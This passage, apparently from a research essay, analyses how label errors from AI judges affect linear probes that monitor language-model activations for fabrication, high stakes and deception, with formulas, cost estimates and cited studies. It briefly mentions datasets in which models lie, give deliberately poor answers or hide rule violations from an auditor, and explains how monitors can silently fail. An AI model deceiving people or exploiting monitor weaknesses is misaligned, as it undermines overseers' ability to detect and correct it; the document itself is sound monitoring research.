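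The second reason is limited data. Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 activations per token, and with fewer examples than activations, a linear probe can usually fit any labelling perfectly, including the wrong labels. A penalty on large weights limits this, but only more data lets the random errors average out.

### How much more data the probe needs

The amount is easiest to calculate for a mean-difference probe, a linear probe whose weights are the average activations of the positives minus those of the negatives. Let $a$ be the share of examples labelled positive that are truly negative (1 minus the precision), and let $b$ be the share of examples labelled negative that are truly positive.

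Suppose one activation averages 3 among true positives and 1 among true negatives, with $a$ = 0.2 and $b$ = 0.1. The marked positives then average 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6, and the marked negatives 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. The wrong labels have pulled the two averages together, from 2 apart to 1.4. If $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the true averages, the general formula is:

$$[(1-a)\mu_1 + a\mu_0] - [b\mu_1 + (1-b)\mu_0] = (1-a-b)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

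The difference between the marked groups' averages shrinks by the same factor, $1-a-b$, for every activation, so the probe's weights keep their correct proportions. But the chance variation in those averages doesn't shrink with it. That variation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so making up for the smaller difference takes about $1/(1-a-b)^2$ times as many examples. This is approximate, partly because mixing the classes also changes the spread within each marked group.

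| Prevalence | Precision of the flags | $1-a-b$ | Flagged outputs needed, compared with verified positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 18% | 0.18 | 30 times |
| 5% | 70% | 0.70 | 2.1 times |
| 30% | 95% | 0.91 | 1.2 times |

All three rows use the judge from the running example, whose flags are mostly wrong at low prevalence because negatives vastly outnumber positives. Its random errors hardly matter when a developer uses it to label outputs elicited with well-chosen prompts, but when the developer uses it to search ordinary traffic for a rare behaviour, the errors make its flags almost useless unless there are a great many flags.

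Whether it is cheaper to check flags by hand or to train on about 30 times as many unchecked ones depends on how long each check takes. At the earlier prices of 1.6 cents to generate and judge an output and $1.50 for a three-minute human check, 100 verified positives cost about $1,165. Reaching the same accuracy with unchecked flags would take about 2,960 of them, which means generating about 121,000 outputs for $1,940. Checking is cheaper as long as each check costs less than about $2.90, which pays for just under six minutes. If each check takes half an hour, the verified positives cost about $8,455, more than four times as much as the unchecked flags.

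This comparison holds only if the errors are random. If the judge tends to wrongly flag a certain kind of good output, more data will make the probe better at flagging that kind too.

### Scores measured against wrong labels

Wrong labels in the test set affect the measured AUROC differently from wrong labels in the training set, because a larger test set doesn't help. AUROC compares a random marked positive with a random marked negative. Suppose the probe's true AUROC is $A$. The pair can take one of three forms:

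- Both marks are right, with probability $(1-a)(1-b)$. The marked positive scores higher with probability $A$.
- Both marks are wrong, with probability $ab$. The marked positive is really the negative, so it scores higher with probability $1-A$.
- One mark is wrong. The two outputs belong to the same true class, so each is equally likely to score higher.

Adding these up gives:

$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (1-a-b)(A - 0.5)$$

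*Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) contains an equivalent equation, written as a loss to minimise instead of a score to maximise.

At a precision of 18%, a probe with a true AUROC of 0.95 would have a measured AUROC of only 0.58, and a developer might well discard it. The measured difference between two probes would also shrink to 18% of the true difference. Probes with true AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.90 would have measured scores only 0.009 apart, and a developer would need a very large test set to tell which was better.

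The measured catch rate falls even more. If McKenzie and colleagues' best probe were tested on the unchecked flags, it would catch 43% of the 18% that are real and 1% of the rest, so its measured catch rate would be 9% instead of 43%. Its measured false-alarm rate would stay close to 1%, since almost all the unflagged outputs are true negatives.

A developer who knows $a$ and $b$ can reverse the formula to estimate the true AUROC, but doing so also multiplies the standard error by $1/(1-a-b)$. If the measured score has a standard error of 0.02, the corrected score has one of 0.022 at 95% precision and 0.11 at 18% precision, which is too large for the estimate to be of much practical use.

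### A test on the fabrication probes

Obeso and colleagues measured their probes against Claude's labels. They note that errors in those labels set an upper limit on performance, but do not calculate it. The following calculation, which is not theirs, uses their figures to test whether Claude's errors could be random.

If half of the items in a test set were fabricated, the rates from the audit (80.6% of planted errors caught, 15.8% of sound items wrongly flagged) would give $a$ = 0.164 and $b$ = 0.187. Even a perfect detector would then score only 0.5 + 0.649 × 0.5 = 0.825, and no other mix of fabricated and sound items would raise this noticeably. Yet on Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe scored 0.87 and the probe with LoRA adapters 0.90.

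Much of the conflict comes from counting Claude's misses. Claude missed planted errors only by not picking them out for checking, and the researchers scored their probes only on items that Claude had picked out. A missed fabrication therefore never enters the test, so $b$ is close to 0 and only the false alarms remain. How far they lower the ceiling depends on how many of the scored items are truly fabricated:

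| Scored items that are truly fabricated | Scored items that Claude would mark as fabricated | Highest AUROC a perfect detector could measure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | 0.71 |
| 20% | 33% | 0.81 |
| 30% | 41% | 0.87 |
| 40% | 49% | 0.90 |
| 50% | 58% | 0.93 |

Even a perfect probe could get a measured AUROC of 0.90 only if at least 39% of the scored items were truly fabricated. If the probe's true AUROC were 0.95, the share would have to be 56%. On the questions that Obeso and colleagues added themselves, the LoRA probe's measured AUROC was 0.927, which even a perfect probe could reach only if at least 48% of the items were truly fabricated.

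Shares this high would mean that around half of the names, dates and citations from a 70-billion-parameter model were wrong. That isn't impossible, since the prompts pushed the models to give as many details as possible. The labels are public, so anyone can count how many items Claude marked as fabricated. If Claude marked fewer than about 48% of the items in the test that gave 0.90, random errors at the audited rate can't explain that score.

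One possible explanation is that Claude wrongly flags fewer true statements in real replies than it did in the audit. Obeso and colleagues say that rewriting the Wikipedia passages for the audit could have introduced mistakes, which Claude would have been right to flag, though they didn't observe any. Wikipedia passages may also contain more obscure details than the true statements a model makes from memory. If the false-positive rate were 5% instead of 15.8%, a perfect detector could score 0.90 with only 17% of the items fabricated.

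The other explanation is that the errors aren't random with respect to the activations. Claude's instructions to be sceptical of obscure claims make it likely to flag true facts that are hard to verify. The monitored model's activations probably also differ between facts it has learned well and facts it has barely learned. A probe could then give high scores to the same true but obscure items that Claude wrongly flags. The test would count these shared mistakes as successes, which would make the measured score too high instead of too low.

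Both explanations may be partly right, but the second seems hard to avoid when the labelling instructions single out obscure claims. The researchers could easily test it with the audit text, because they know which of its items are sound. They could run the probe on the sound items and compare its scores for those Claude flagged with its scores for those Claude cleared. If Claude's false alarms are random, the probe should separate the two groups no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.5.

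### Experiments with flipped labels

Researchers can also create random errors by flipping correct labels. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, did this with 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a message is spam or a news headline made the front page. They flipped between 0 and 50% of the training labels, in 11 equal steps, and left the test labels unchanged. The probes used activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, at the last token of each text.

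The researchers tested whether a different kind of probe is less affected by wrong labels. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of the features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as mentions of living rooms. A probe that uses only a few such features might be less able to fit wrong labels. The researchers trained a probe on the 128 features, out of about 16,000, whose averages differed most between the two classes, and compared it with an ordinary linear probe.

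The autoencoder probe showed no meaningful advantage at any level of label flipping, and the result was the same on Llama-3.1-8B. This is a good reason for a developer with noisy labels to keep the simpler probe.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes early wins on some very noisy data sets, which initially excited the researchers. In those comparisons, they took whichever method scored best on the test data. When they instead chose between the methods on separate validation data, as a developer would have to, they could no longer reliably pick the better one, and they concluded that the wins were probably due to chance.

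Goodfire, a company that works on interpreting neural networks, makes the opposite claim in *Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection*. It trained probes to find personal information in text and found that autoencoder probes did better than other methods under label noise. It argues that academic comparisons use cleaner data than real projects have. That may be true, but its result comes from a single application, while the Kantamneni result is an average over 113 tasks.

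The mean-difference formula predicts how much flipped labels should hurt a probe. In a balanced set with 25% of the labels flipped, $1-a-b$ is 0.5, so a probe needs four times as much data as it would with clean labels, and 1,024 such examples should be worth about 256 clean ones. With 40% flipped, they should be worth only about 41. At 50%, the labels are pure noise. Kantamneni and colleagues also trained probes on between 2 and 1,024 clean examples, so their data would allow a direct test of this prediction.

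Flipping labels also makes it harder to choose a probe's settings, because a developer usually picks the ones that score best on held-out examples, some of which are mislabelled too. The researchers therefore didn't use held-out scores to choose between the two kinds of probe in this experiment. If the errors are random, the best settings should still score highest on average, but with 25% of labels flipped, a true difference of 0.02 AUROC shrinks to 0.01. A few hundred held-out examples are too few to detect that reliably.

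*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) looks at wrong labels in fine-tuning, where training changes the language model itself. The researchers fine-tuned several models on deliberately damaged data and then trained probes on each layer. Flipped labels in sentiment analysis did more damage than any other combination of noise and task. The early layers hardly changed, while the layers that held more information about the task changed more.

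Wrong labels can't change the activations of a frozen language model, but they might if the probe is trained with LoRA adapters, which is closer to fine-tuning. Nobody appears to have measured this for probes.

### Labelling the same output more than once

If a judge's mistakes are random and independent from one reading to the next, repeated readings cancel most of them out. Suppose the judge in the running example reads each of 10,000 outputs three times and the majority verdict becomes the label. Its sensitivity rises from 0.90 to 0.97, and its false-positive rate falls from 2% to 0.12%. At a prevalence of 0.5%, the precision of the flags rises from 18% to 80%, and the extra data needed falls from 30 times to about 1.5 times.

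Almost all of this gain comes from the outputs that the judge flagged the first time. A developer can have the judge reread only those 244 twice and keep the ones it flags at least once more. This takes 488 extra readings instead of 20,000, costs about $3, and raises precision to 85%.

When positives and negatives are about equally common, labelling each example more than once is usually a poor use of money. Suppose 16% of the examples marked positive and 16% of those marked negative are mislabelled. Matching 1,000 correctly labelled examples would take about 2,160 examples with one label each, or 1,340 examples with three labels each (4,030 labels in total). Three labels per example are cheaper only if generating an output costs at least 2.3 times as much as labelling it once.

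*Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) shows a similar trade-off in a related problem, estimating the best AUROC any classifier could achieve on a data set. When each of $n$ examples has the average of $m$ noisy labels, the paper's bound on the estimation error is of order $m^{-1/2} + n^{-1/3}$. Collecting four times as many labels per example halves the first term but doesn't change the second.

As with two judges, repeated readings help less when their errors aren't independent, and a judge that misreads a sentence once will probably misread it again. If the judge flags half of its false positives every time, a majority vote over three readings gives a precision of roughly a third, and the probe still needs about ten times the data. Changing the judge or its prompt between readings should help more than repeating the same call.

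### Correcting the loss

A developer can also leave the labels as they are and change how the probe learns from them. *Learning with Noisy Labels* describes a corrected loss whose average over the judge's random errors equals the loss on the true labels. If $\ell_+$ is the usual loss for a positive label and $\ell_-$ for a negative one, the corrected versions are:

$$\tilde\ell_+ = \frac{Sp\,\ell_+ - (1-Se)\,\ell_-}{Se+Sp-1}, \qquad \tilde\ell_- = \frac{Se\,\ell_- - (1-Sp)\,\ell_+}{Se+Sp-1}$$

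For the judge in the example, the corrected loss for a marked positive is $(0.98\,\ell_+ - 0.10\,\ell_-)/0.88$. The subtracted term compensates for positives that the judge marked negative elsewhere in the data. If the probe scores a marked positive at 0.9, $\ell_+$ is 0.105 and $\ell_-$ is 2.303, so the corrected loss is −0.14. The corrected loss keeps falling without limit as the score approaches 1, so a probe trained on a small dataset may become severely overconfident, a problem that a bounded loss avoids.

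A *symmetric* loss doesn't require the error rates. For any probe score $p$, the losses for a positive and a negative label add up to the same constant. One example is a loss of $1-p$ for a positive label and $p$ for a negative one. With this loss, a single wrong label adds at most 1 to the total, whereas the usual loss adds 6.9 when the probe gives an example labelled positive a score of 0.001.

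To optimise AUROC, the developer applies a symmetric loss to the difference in score between an example labelled positive and one labelled negative. Pairs whose examples truly belong to the same class then add a constant to the loss on average, whatever the probe does. *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) explains that the developer doesn't need to know how many labels are wrong for this to work. But to minimise the ordinary error rate, the developer needs to know the share of true positives in each labelled group and how common positives are where the probe will be used.

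Corrected losses add no labelling cost, but they don't recover the information lost to wrong labels, so the probe still needs the extra data. They are most useful when a developer needs accurate probabilities and has measured the judge's error rates well. There is less to correct when a probe only has to rank outputs, because random errors leave the ranking intact on average.

Obeso and colleagues used a simpler adjustment for fabrications that Claude missed. Their training treats all text outside the labelled items as negative, so it penalises a probe for correctly flagging a missed fabrication. To reduce the effect of these wrong penalties, they gave each token inside a labelled item ten times the weight of a token outside one. The same approach suits any data set in which the positive and negative labels are not equally reliable.

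### Rechecking the labels a probe disputes

Confident learning is a method in which a probe trained on noisy labels can help find the wrong ones. The developer splits the data into parts and scores each part with a probe trained on the others, so that no probe scores an example it was trained on. An example is suspicious if its score is more typical of the opposite label. A common rule is to flag an example labelled negative if it scores above the average for examples labelled positive. A person then checks the suspicious examples and corrects or removes those that are mislabelled.

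Suppose a balanced set of 1,000 examples has 160 wrong labels, and the probe classifies 90% of examples correctly. If the errors are random, the probe's predictions will differ from about 144 of the wrong labels and 84 of the right ones. Checking these 228 examples and correcting the wrong labels cuts the share of wrong labels in the set from 16% to 1.6%. By the mean-difference formula, the set was worth about 460 clean examples before the check and about 940 afterwards.

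Checking costs $342 at $1.50 per check. Improving the probe by the same amount with additional noisy data would take about 1,030 examples. At 1.6 cents each, these would cost only $16, so checking isn't worthwhile. But if each example needs its own web search at 70 cents, they would cost about $730, and checking is the better choice.

Kantamneni and colleagues came across real label errors in a similar way in CoLA, an established data set of sentences that linguists have marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. Some of the labels that their classifiers most confidently contradicted were plainly wrong. For example, CoLA marks "Susan hopes herself to sleep" as grammatical. They then had three language models label 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority label differed from CoLA's for 25% of them. An earlier check with native speakers had found 13% disagreement, so some of the 25% probably reflects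 mistakes by the models.

This method works poorly when most of the positive labels are wrong. At 18% precision, 82% of the examples labelled positive are really negatives, so the rule's cut-off is far too low and it would dispute many correct negative labels. The method also shouldn't be used to clean the same probe's test set, because a person who checks only the labels the probe disputes will correct errors that count against the probe but leave those that count in its favour, making its measured score too high.

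### Checking only the flagged outputs

For rare behaviours, the two-stage method, in which a person checks only what the judge flagged, is usually enough. In the running example, the five positives left among the unflagged outputs make $b$ only 0.0005, which has practically no effect on training or on the measured AUROC. At a prevalence of 30%, however, 4.2% of the unflagged outputs would be positive, and a true AUROC of 0.95 would be measured as about 0.93.

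Even the earlier reviewer with a 10% error rate, who leaves the flags at 67% precision, cuts the extra data needed from 30 times to about 2.2 times. The 199 flagged outputs that turn out to be sound are also worth keeping as negatives, because the judge wrongly flagged them and the probe might too.

Machine-learning researchers call a mix of checked positives and many unchecked outputs positive-unlabelled data. Standard methods for such data often assume that the known positives are a random sample of all positives, but a judge may find some kinds more easily than others. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) describes a method that estimates each output's chance of having been labelled and allows for it when optimising AUROC. When the researchers added random errors to these estimates, with a standard deviation of up to 0.15, performance tended to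 fall as the errors grew, but only slightly on several data sets. The method can give more weight to kinds of positive that the judge rarely finds, but not to kinds that the judge never finds.

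## Systematic label errors, which the probe can learn

Random label errors average out as the training set grows. A *systematic label error* depends on something in the text besides its true class, such as its length, tone or topic, and more data doesn't remove it. The argument that a probe will learn such errors has three premises:

1. The judge makes more mistakes on texts that have a certain feature.
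2. The monitored model's activations encode that feature.
3. Training rewards the probe for predicting the judge's label, whether the label is right or wrong.

If all three conditions hold, the probe can predict the labels better by using the feature, so training gives the feature some weight. With more data, the probe learns the judge's mistakes more precisely. If the same judge also labels the test set, each copied mistake is scored as correct.

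The third premise follows from the loss, which depends only on the label. There is good evidence for the first. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 open models as judges on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which the answer that looks better is worse. The judges agreed with human labels on only 45.6% of the pairs, which is worse than guessing. This shows that judges' mistakes can follow surface features, though it isn't an ordinary error rate because LLMBar is designed to mislead judges.

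The second premise is the most likely to fail. If a judge wrongly flags a citation because a website was down during its search, nothing in the monitored model's activations corresponds to that mistake, so the error is random for the probe. But the probe could learn a judge's bias on length. Mukherjee and Sitaram removed this bias by deleting a few directions from the judges' activations, and a monitored model is the same kind of network, so it probably encodes length too.

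### A judge biased towards long answers

Suppose a judge labels 500 long answers and 500 short ones, and half of each group contain a fabrication. The judge labels every short answer and every sound long answer correctly, but it flags only 20% of the long answers that contain a fabrication, because long answers look thorough. The monitored model's activations contain a warning sign in 80% of fabricated answers and 20% of sound ones, regardless of length.

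| Answer | Truly fabricated | Marked fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Short, with the warning sign | 80% | 80% |
| Short, without it | 20% | 20% |
| Long, with the warning sign | 80% | 16% |
| Long, without it | 20% | 4% |

A probe trained on the judge's labels learns to predict the right-hand column. It therefore scores a long answer with the warning sign below a short answer without it, even though the long answer is four times as likely to contain a fabrication. If the monitor flags the top-scoring quarter of answers, it catches 80% of the short fabrications and none of the long ones.

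With 250 answers of each kind, the standard error of the difference between 16% and 20% is 3.4 percentage points, so a sample could still show the right order by chance. With a hundred times as many answers, the standard error is 0.34 points, and the probe will almost certainly learn the wrong order.

The judge's labels also hide the damage:

| Probe trained on | AUROC on the true labels | AUROC on the judge's labels |
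|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Judge's labels | 0.65 | 0.85 |

A developer who tests both probes on the judge's labels will choose the worse one. The number of wrong labels is a poor guide to how much harm they do. The judge made 200 mistakes in this example. If it had missed the same number of fabrications at random, the probe would have learned rates of 48% with the warning sign and 12% without it, and its true AUROC would still have been 0.80.

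### GPT-4o's idea of high stakes

McKenzie and colleagues concede that their probe may reproduce GPT-4o's particular idea of a high-stakes conversation, because GPT-4o labelled both their training data and their test data. They still consider the approach valid because people agreed with GPT-4o at least as well as they agreed with each other, and because GPT-4o's ratings correlate with some dangerous behaviours that other researchers had identified independently.

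An overall agreement rate can hide a cluster of mistakes. The judge in the example above labels 80% of all answers correctly but only 60% of long ones. A more direct check would be whether the probe's predictions match the human labels or GPT-4o's in conversations where the two differ. At the average rate of disagreement, only about 16 of the 120 conversations that people labelled could be used for this.

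The correlations provide weaker support. The researchers compared GPT-4o's stakes ratings with deception by Llama-3.3-70B in several data sets. Higher stakes correlated with more deception in two of them, one about lying and one about deliberately poor answers. They found no clear relation in MASK or in a set of role-playing scenarios. In a set where the model could hide a rule violation from an auditor, higher stakes correlated with less deception. The researchers call these results very unclear.

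The MASK result also points to a possible systematic error. GPT-4o's ratings followed the pressure on the model much more closely than whether the model lied. GPT-4o may have rated a conversation as high-stakes because it contained an attempt to make the model lie. If so, a probe trained on its ratings could learn to detect pressure.

The probe did unusually well on Aya Redteaming, the data set on which people and GPT-4o agreed least. It beat every other classifier except a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, the model whose activations the probe uses. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the concept of high stakes is especially fuzzy in this data set and may vary between language models. If so, the probe's score partly measures how closely Llama's concept matches GPT-4o's.

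### Truer labels or more predictable ones

A probe's AUROC can also mislead a developer who is choosing between labellers. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-8B to detect wrong answers to trivia and science questions. They compared training labels from three sources: Rouge, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with the reference answer's; AlignScore, a trained model that scores whether one text is consistent with another; and a judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Probes trained on the judge's labels consistently had the highest AUROC, and Srey and colleagues recommend such labels because they capture meaning better than word matching does.

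That recommendation is probably right, but the AUROC doesn't establish it. The study used Gemini as its default standard of correctness, and a probe trained on Gemini's labels has an advantage on a test set that Gemini labelled, even where Gemini is wrong. Testing each probe on labels from its own labeller wouldn't help either, because the AUROC would then measure how predictable each labeller is. If a labeller marked every long answer correct and every short one wrong, a probe could reach an AUROC of 1 on those labels by tracking length, without detecting any errors.

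The better reasons to prefer the judge are that Rouge penalises a correct answer for using different words than the reference answer, and a long answer for containing extra ones. Santilli and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, showed that AUROC is distorted when a detector and the method that labels its test set both depend on length. Language-model judges depended on length the least of the labelling methods they compared.

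Srey and colleagues also checked their judges against people and found high but imperfect agreement. They used a different judge, GPT-5.4 mini, for claims from long texts because it agreed with people substantially more often on those claims. They say their scores should be read as agreement with the chosen labelling method.

### Wrong answer keys and a rule based on length

Systematic errors do little harm if they are rare. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether two Qwen3 models had solved hard mathematics problems. Their stored labels marked some correct answers as wrong, for instance when a model answered "true" and the answer key had "yes". Such errors depend on the form of the answer, which the activations very probably encode.

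Correcting the labels raised the AUROC by at most 0.004. The largest change to any result was a fall from 79.7% to 77.9% in the share of one kind of failure that the larger model's probe missed. If the probe had copied many of the labelling mistakes, correcting the test labels should have lowered its AUROC, because the copied mistakes would no longer have counted as correct.

The study also shows why surface features make useful baselines. A classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as the number and length of its sentences, had an AUROC of 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one, compared with the probe's 0.81 for both. The classifier therefore achieved most of the probe's performance without reading any activations. When the researchers removed the influence of five variables, including length and problem difficulty, the probe's AUROC fell to about 0.73 for the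 smaller model and 0.72 for the larger one.

Subhnil and colleagues also tried to find the step at which a failed solution became unrecoverable. They labelled this step with rollouts, having the model continue from different points in its solution and counting how often it reached the right answer. A rule that guessed a step at a fixed fraction of the solution's length beat two kinds of probe in all 20 pooled runs, even though one of the probes had trained on about two thirds of the test solutions.

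The labels came from rollouts, so the probe isn't copying a judge. The researchers suspect that the labels are too noisy for the probes to show what they have learned. An average of five probes of another kind slightly beat the length rule under one training setting. But if a length rule does as well as a probe, the developer has no evidence that the probe detects anything more than length.

### Ten dollars of labels against rollouts

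*JuDi* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares cheap judge labels with rollout labels for a different task, speculative decoding. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them, which is faster than having the large model write every token. Some drafts differ harmlessly from what the large model would have written, and a linear classifier can learn which differences matter. The classifier reads the joined activations of both models, so it is a linear probe on two models.

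Qwen3-Max marked the tokens responsible for the error in each of 2,000 wrong solutions to school mathematics problems, at a total cost of about $10. The rollout method instead tests whether replacing a token changes the final answer. Labelling this problem set with rollouts takes more than 2,700 GPU hours for a 70-billion-parameter model, although the comparison used much smaller models.

The classifier trained on Qwen3-Max's labels did consistently worse at settings that keep most of the large model's accuracy. Copying Qwen3-Max's errors couldn't have improved its score, because the test measured how many final answers were right and how many draft tokens the system accepted. Sun and colleagues think Qwen3-Max marked tokens that looked wrong but didn't always change the answer. That would be a systematic error, which more labels from Qwen3-Max wouldn't fix.

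The rollout labels also have large errors. In a check with four trials, only about a quarter of the tokens were critical every time. Much of this variation comes from randomness in the generated text, which should partly average out in training. The rollout classifier's advantage therefore fits the idea that noisy labels of the right property can be more useful than more consistent labels of a slightly different one. But this classifier also trained on the full set of problems instead of 2,000 examples, which may explain some or all of its advantage.

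### Dropping the unclear cases

A common way to clean labels is to discard examples on which the judge is unsure. McKenzie and colleagues removed conversations that GPT-4o rated between 4 and 7 out of 10 for stakes, along with those on which it reported low confidence. They did this to both their training data and their test data. (For the test data, the paper gives the confidence cut-off as 6 in one place and 8 in another.)

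Discarding examples that the judge labelled with low confidence is often sensible in training. It removes many doubtful labels, and the developer can easily replace the examples when labels are cheap. But filtering by confidence is a poor defence against systematic errors. A judge that favours long answers may label a long fabrication as sound with high confidence. The filter then keeps that wrong label and discards examples on which the judge's low confidence was justified.

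In testing, the filter makes the score look better than the probe will be in use. Suppose 20% of positives and 20% of negatives are borderline. The probe ranks a positive above a negative 95% of the time if both are clear, 80% if one is borderline, and 60% if both are. Its AUROC on the whole set is:

$$0.64 \times 0.95 + 0.32 \times 0.80 + 0.04 \times 0.60 = 0.89$$

After filtering out the borderline conversations, the developer would measure 0.95. They would get the same result if 40% of each class were borderline, although the true figure would then be 0.82, because a monitor in use has to score the borderline conversations too.

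Some borderline cases may have no correct label, since even careful people disagree about them, and a probe shouldn't be penalized on those. A developer who filters them out can still report the share of examples removed, and give a separate score for the borderline cases that people could settle. Filtering can also remove far more than the mistakes it targets. When Subhnil and colleagues removed every problem whose correct answer was yes, no or a letter, they lost 47% of the smaller model's incorrect solutions.

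### A second judge with different errors

A second judge can expose a systematic error even if it is no more accurate than the first. Suppose another judge reads the 1,000 long and short answers. It misses 20% of the fabrications at random and never flags a sound answer, so it flags 40% of each group. The original judge flags 50% of short answers but only 10% of long ones. The developer can tell from this contrast that at least one of the judges handles length incorrectly, and could find out which by having people read a few long answers.

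Testing on the new judge's labels also restores the correct ranking of the two probes, although the random misses make both scores too low. The probe trained on true labels would score 0.75, and the probe that copied the original judge would score 0.63.

If the developer wants to combine the judges' labels for training and the systematic error is a missed positive, a flag from either judge should count as a positive label. In the example, this rule catches 84% of long fabrications and all the short ones, and a probe trained on the combined labels returns to a true AUROC of 0.80. Requiring both flags leaves the AUROC at 0.65, because the original judge still misses most of the long fabrications. For systematic false alarms, such as flags on true but obscure facts, requiring both flags works better.

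Two language models may share the bias, though. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that bias directions taken from one judge's activations could shift another judge's scores. A labeller that uses other evidence, such as a database of real citations or a log of which tests passed, is less likely to share a language model's mistakes.

### A random test set with trusted labels

The most reliable safeguard is to have human reviewers label a random sample of the outputs that the monitor will see, and keep that sample out of training. The reviewers shouldn't see the judge's verdicts, which could influence their own.

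This needn't cost much when positives are common. With 100 fabricated and 100 sound answers, the developer could estimate the two probes' true AUROCs with standard errors between 0.03 and 0.04, small enough to distinguish 0.65 from 0.80. At $1.50 per reading, the 200 labels cost $300. For a rare behaviour, the developer can group outputs by probe score, as in the earlier search for missed positives.

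People can make systematic errors too. A tired reviewer may find long answers convincing. For fabrications, requiring reviewers to look up every name and date reduces this problem, because the label then depends less on their impressions.

### Prediction-powered inference

A developer with many judge labels and a few trusted ones doesn't have to choose between them when estimating a rate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced a way to combine them in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. If the judge labels $N$ outputs and people label a separate random sample of $n$, which the judge labels as well, the estimate is:

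$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - f_j)$$

Here $f$ is the judge's label and $y$ is the trusted label, each 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative. The first term is the share of outputs the judge flags. The second term corrects the first using the judge's average error on the sample.

Suppose the judge biased towards long answers labels 10,000 outputs and flags 30% of them. People label another 400 and find 200 fabrications, of which the judge flagged 120 and missed 80. The average correction is 80 / 400 = 0.20, so the estimate is 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50, which is the true rate. The method works even if the errors aren't random and the developer doesn't know that length caused them, as long as the outputs people label come from the same pool as the rest.

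The squared standard error is approximately:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(y-f)}{n} = \frac{0.21}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.16}{400} = 0.00042$$

The combined estimate has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the 400 human labels alone. Reaching 2.1 points with only human labels would take about 590. If the judge were more accurate, with an error rate of 5% and misses and false alarms equally common, the combined estimate would be as precise as one from about 1,670 human labels alone.

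For rare behaviours, the basic method can be worse than ignoring the judge. At a prevalence of 0.5%, the earlier judge, with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, produces enough false alarms to make $y - f$ about four times as variable as $y$ alone. A later version of the method reduces the judge's weight when its labels are unhelpful. The best weight here is about 0.18, which reduces the variance by roughly a sixth compared with ignoring the judge.

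A developer can estimate a probe's false-alarm rate in the same way, by averaging over truly negative outputs. The method can also correct the training loss, by adding the average difference between the loss on trusted labels and the loss on the judge's labels. But a probe has thousands of weights, and a few hundred trusted labels give only a rough estimate of the correction to each one, so the method seems more useful for measuring a probe than for training one.

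### Correcting the judge with a few hundred labels

Trusted labels can also be used to improve the judge before it labels the training set. Mukherjee and Sitaram did this by training a probe with 41 parameters on the judge's activations to predict which of two answers people preferred. Training the probe doesn't change the judge. The judge compares each pair in both orders, so that any preference for the first answer cancels out.

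With 256 human labels, the average accuracy over six judges and four benchmarks was:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge's original verdict | 56.8% |
| Average of both orders | 60.0% |
| Telling the judge to ignore length and position | 61.7% |
| Probe on the judge's activations | 68.2% |

Almost all of the probe's advantage came from two benchmarks where surface features strongly predict the human label, and it made almost no difference on the other two. The researchers suggest first checking how well length alone predicts the human labels. In their data, the probe was worthwhile when a length-only classifier reached about 75% accuracy.

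A probe can do well on such benchmarks just by learning that people preferred the shorter answer. When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features on LLMBar, the accuracy of their strongest probe fell from 84.6% to 68.6%. That was still above the 50.7% it scored with shuffled labels, so the probe had also learned something other than those features.

Correct labels also mattered when the researchers used preference labels from LLMBar to train a small language model. The model agreed with human preferences on 46.3% of test pairs when trained on the judge's verdicts, 78.7% when trained on the probe's labels and 82.5% when trained on human labels. The test had only 80 pairs, so the first figure is consistent with guessing. It shows that the model learned nothing useful from the verdicts, but not that it copied the judge's biases.

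This method may not help much with labelling outputs for a probe. A judge that looks for fabrications usually reads one output at a time, and Mukherjee and Sitaram found no gain on two benchmarks where the judge scored single answers. They also found that removing a judge's length bias didn't by itself bring its verdicts closer to people's. Lightly fine-tuning the judge on the same number of human labels gave an average accuracy of 72.4%, compared with 63.4% for the probe.

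A simpler correction works for single outputs, but only if the developer knows which feature causes the errors. In the example, 256 human labels would cover about 128 long answers and show that 44% of the long answers marked as sound contain fabrications. The developer can train on a label of 0.44 for these answers instead of 0. The probe then stops learning that long answers are safe, and its true AUROC returns to 0.80.

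### Many cheap labels or a few trusted ones

*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) studies how to divide a labelling budget between cheap, less accurate labels and expensive, accurate ones. Mallen and Belrose fine-tuned language models on classification tasks with one kind of label or both. Buying many cheap labels worked best in some conditions, and buying a few accurate ones worked best in others. In a middle range, a mixture reached higher accuracy than either kind alone for the same money.

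Systematic errors help explain why the best choice of labels depends on the budget. In the example, a probe trained on the biased judge's labels can't exceed a true AUROC of 0.65, however many it has. A probe trained on accurate labels can reach 0.80 given enough of them, but with only ten it will probably be close to useless. Cheap labels therefore tend to produce the better probe when the budget is very small, but accurate labels do once the developer can afford enough of them.

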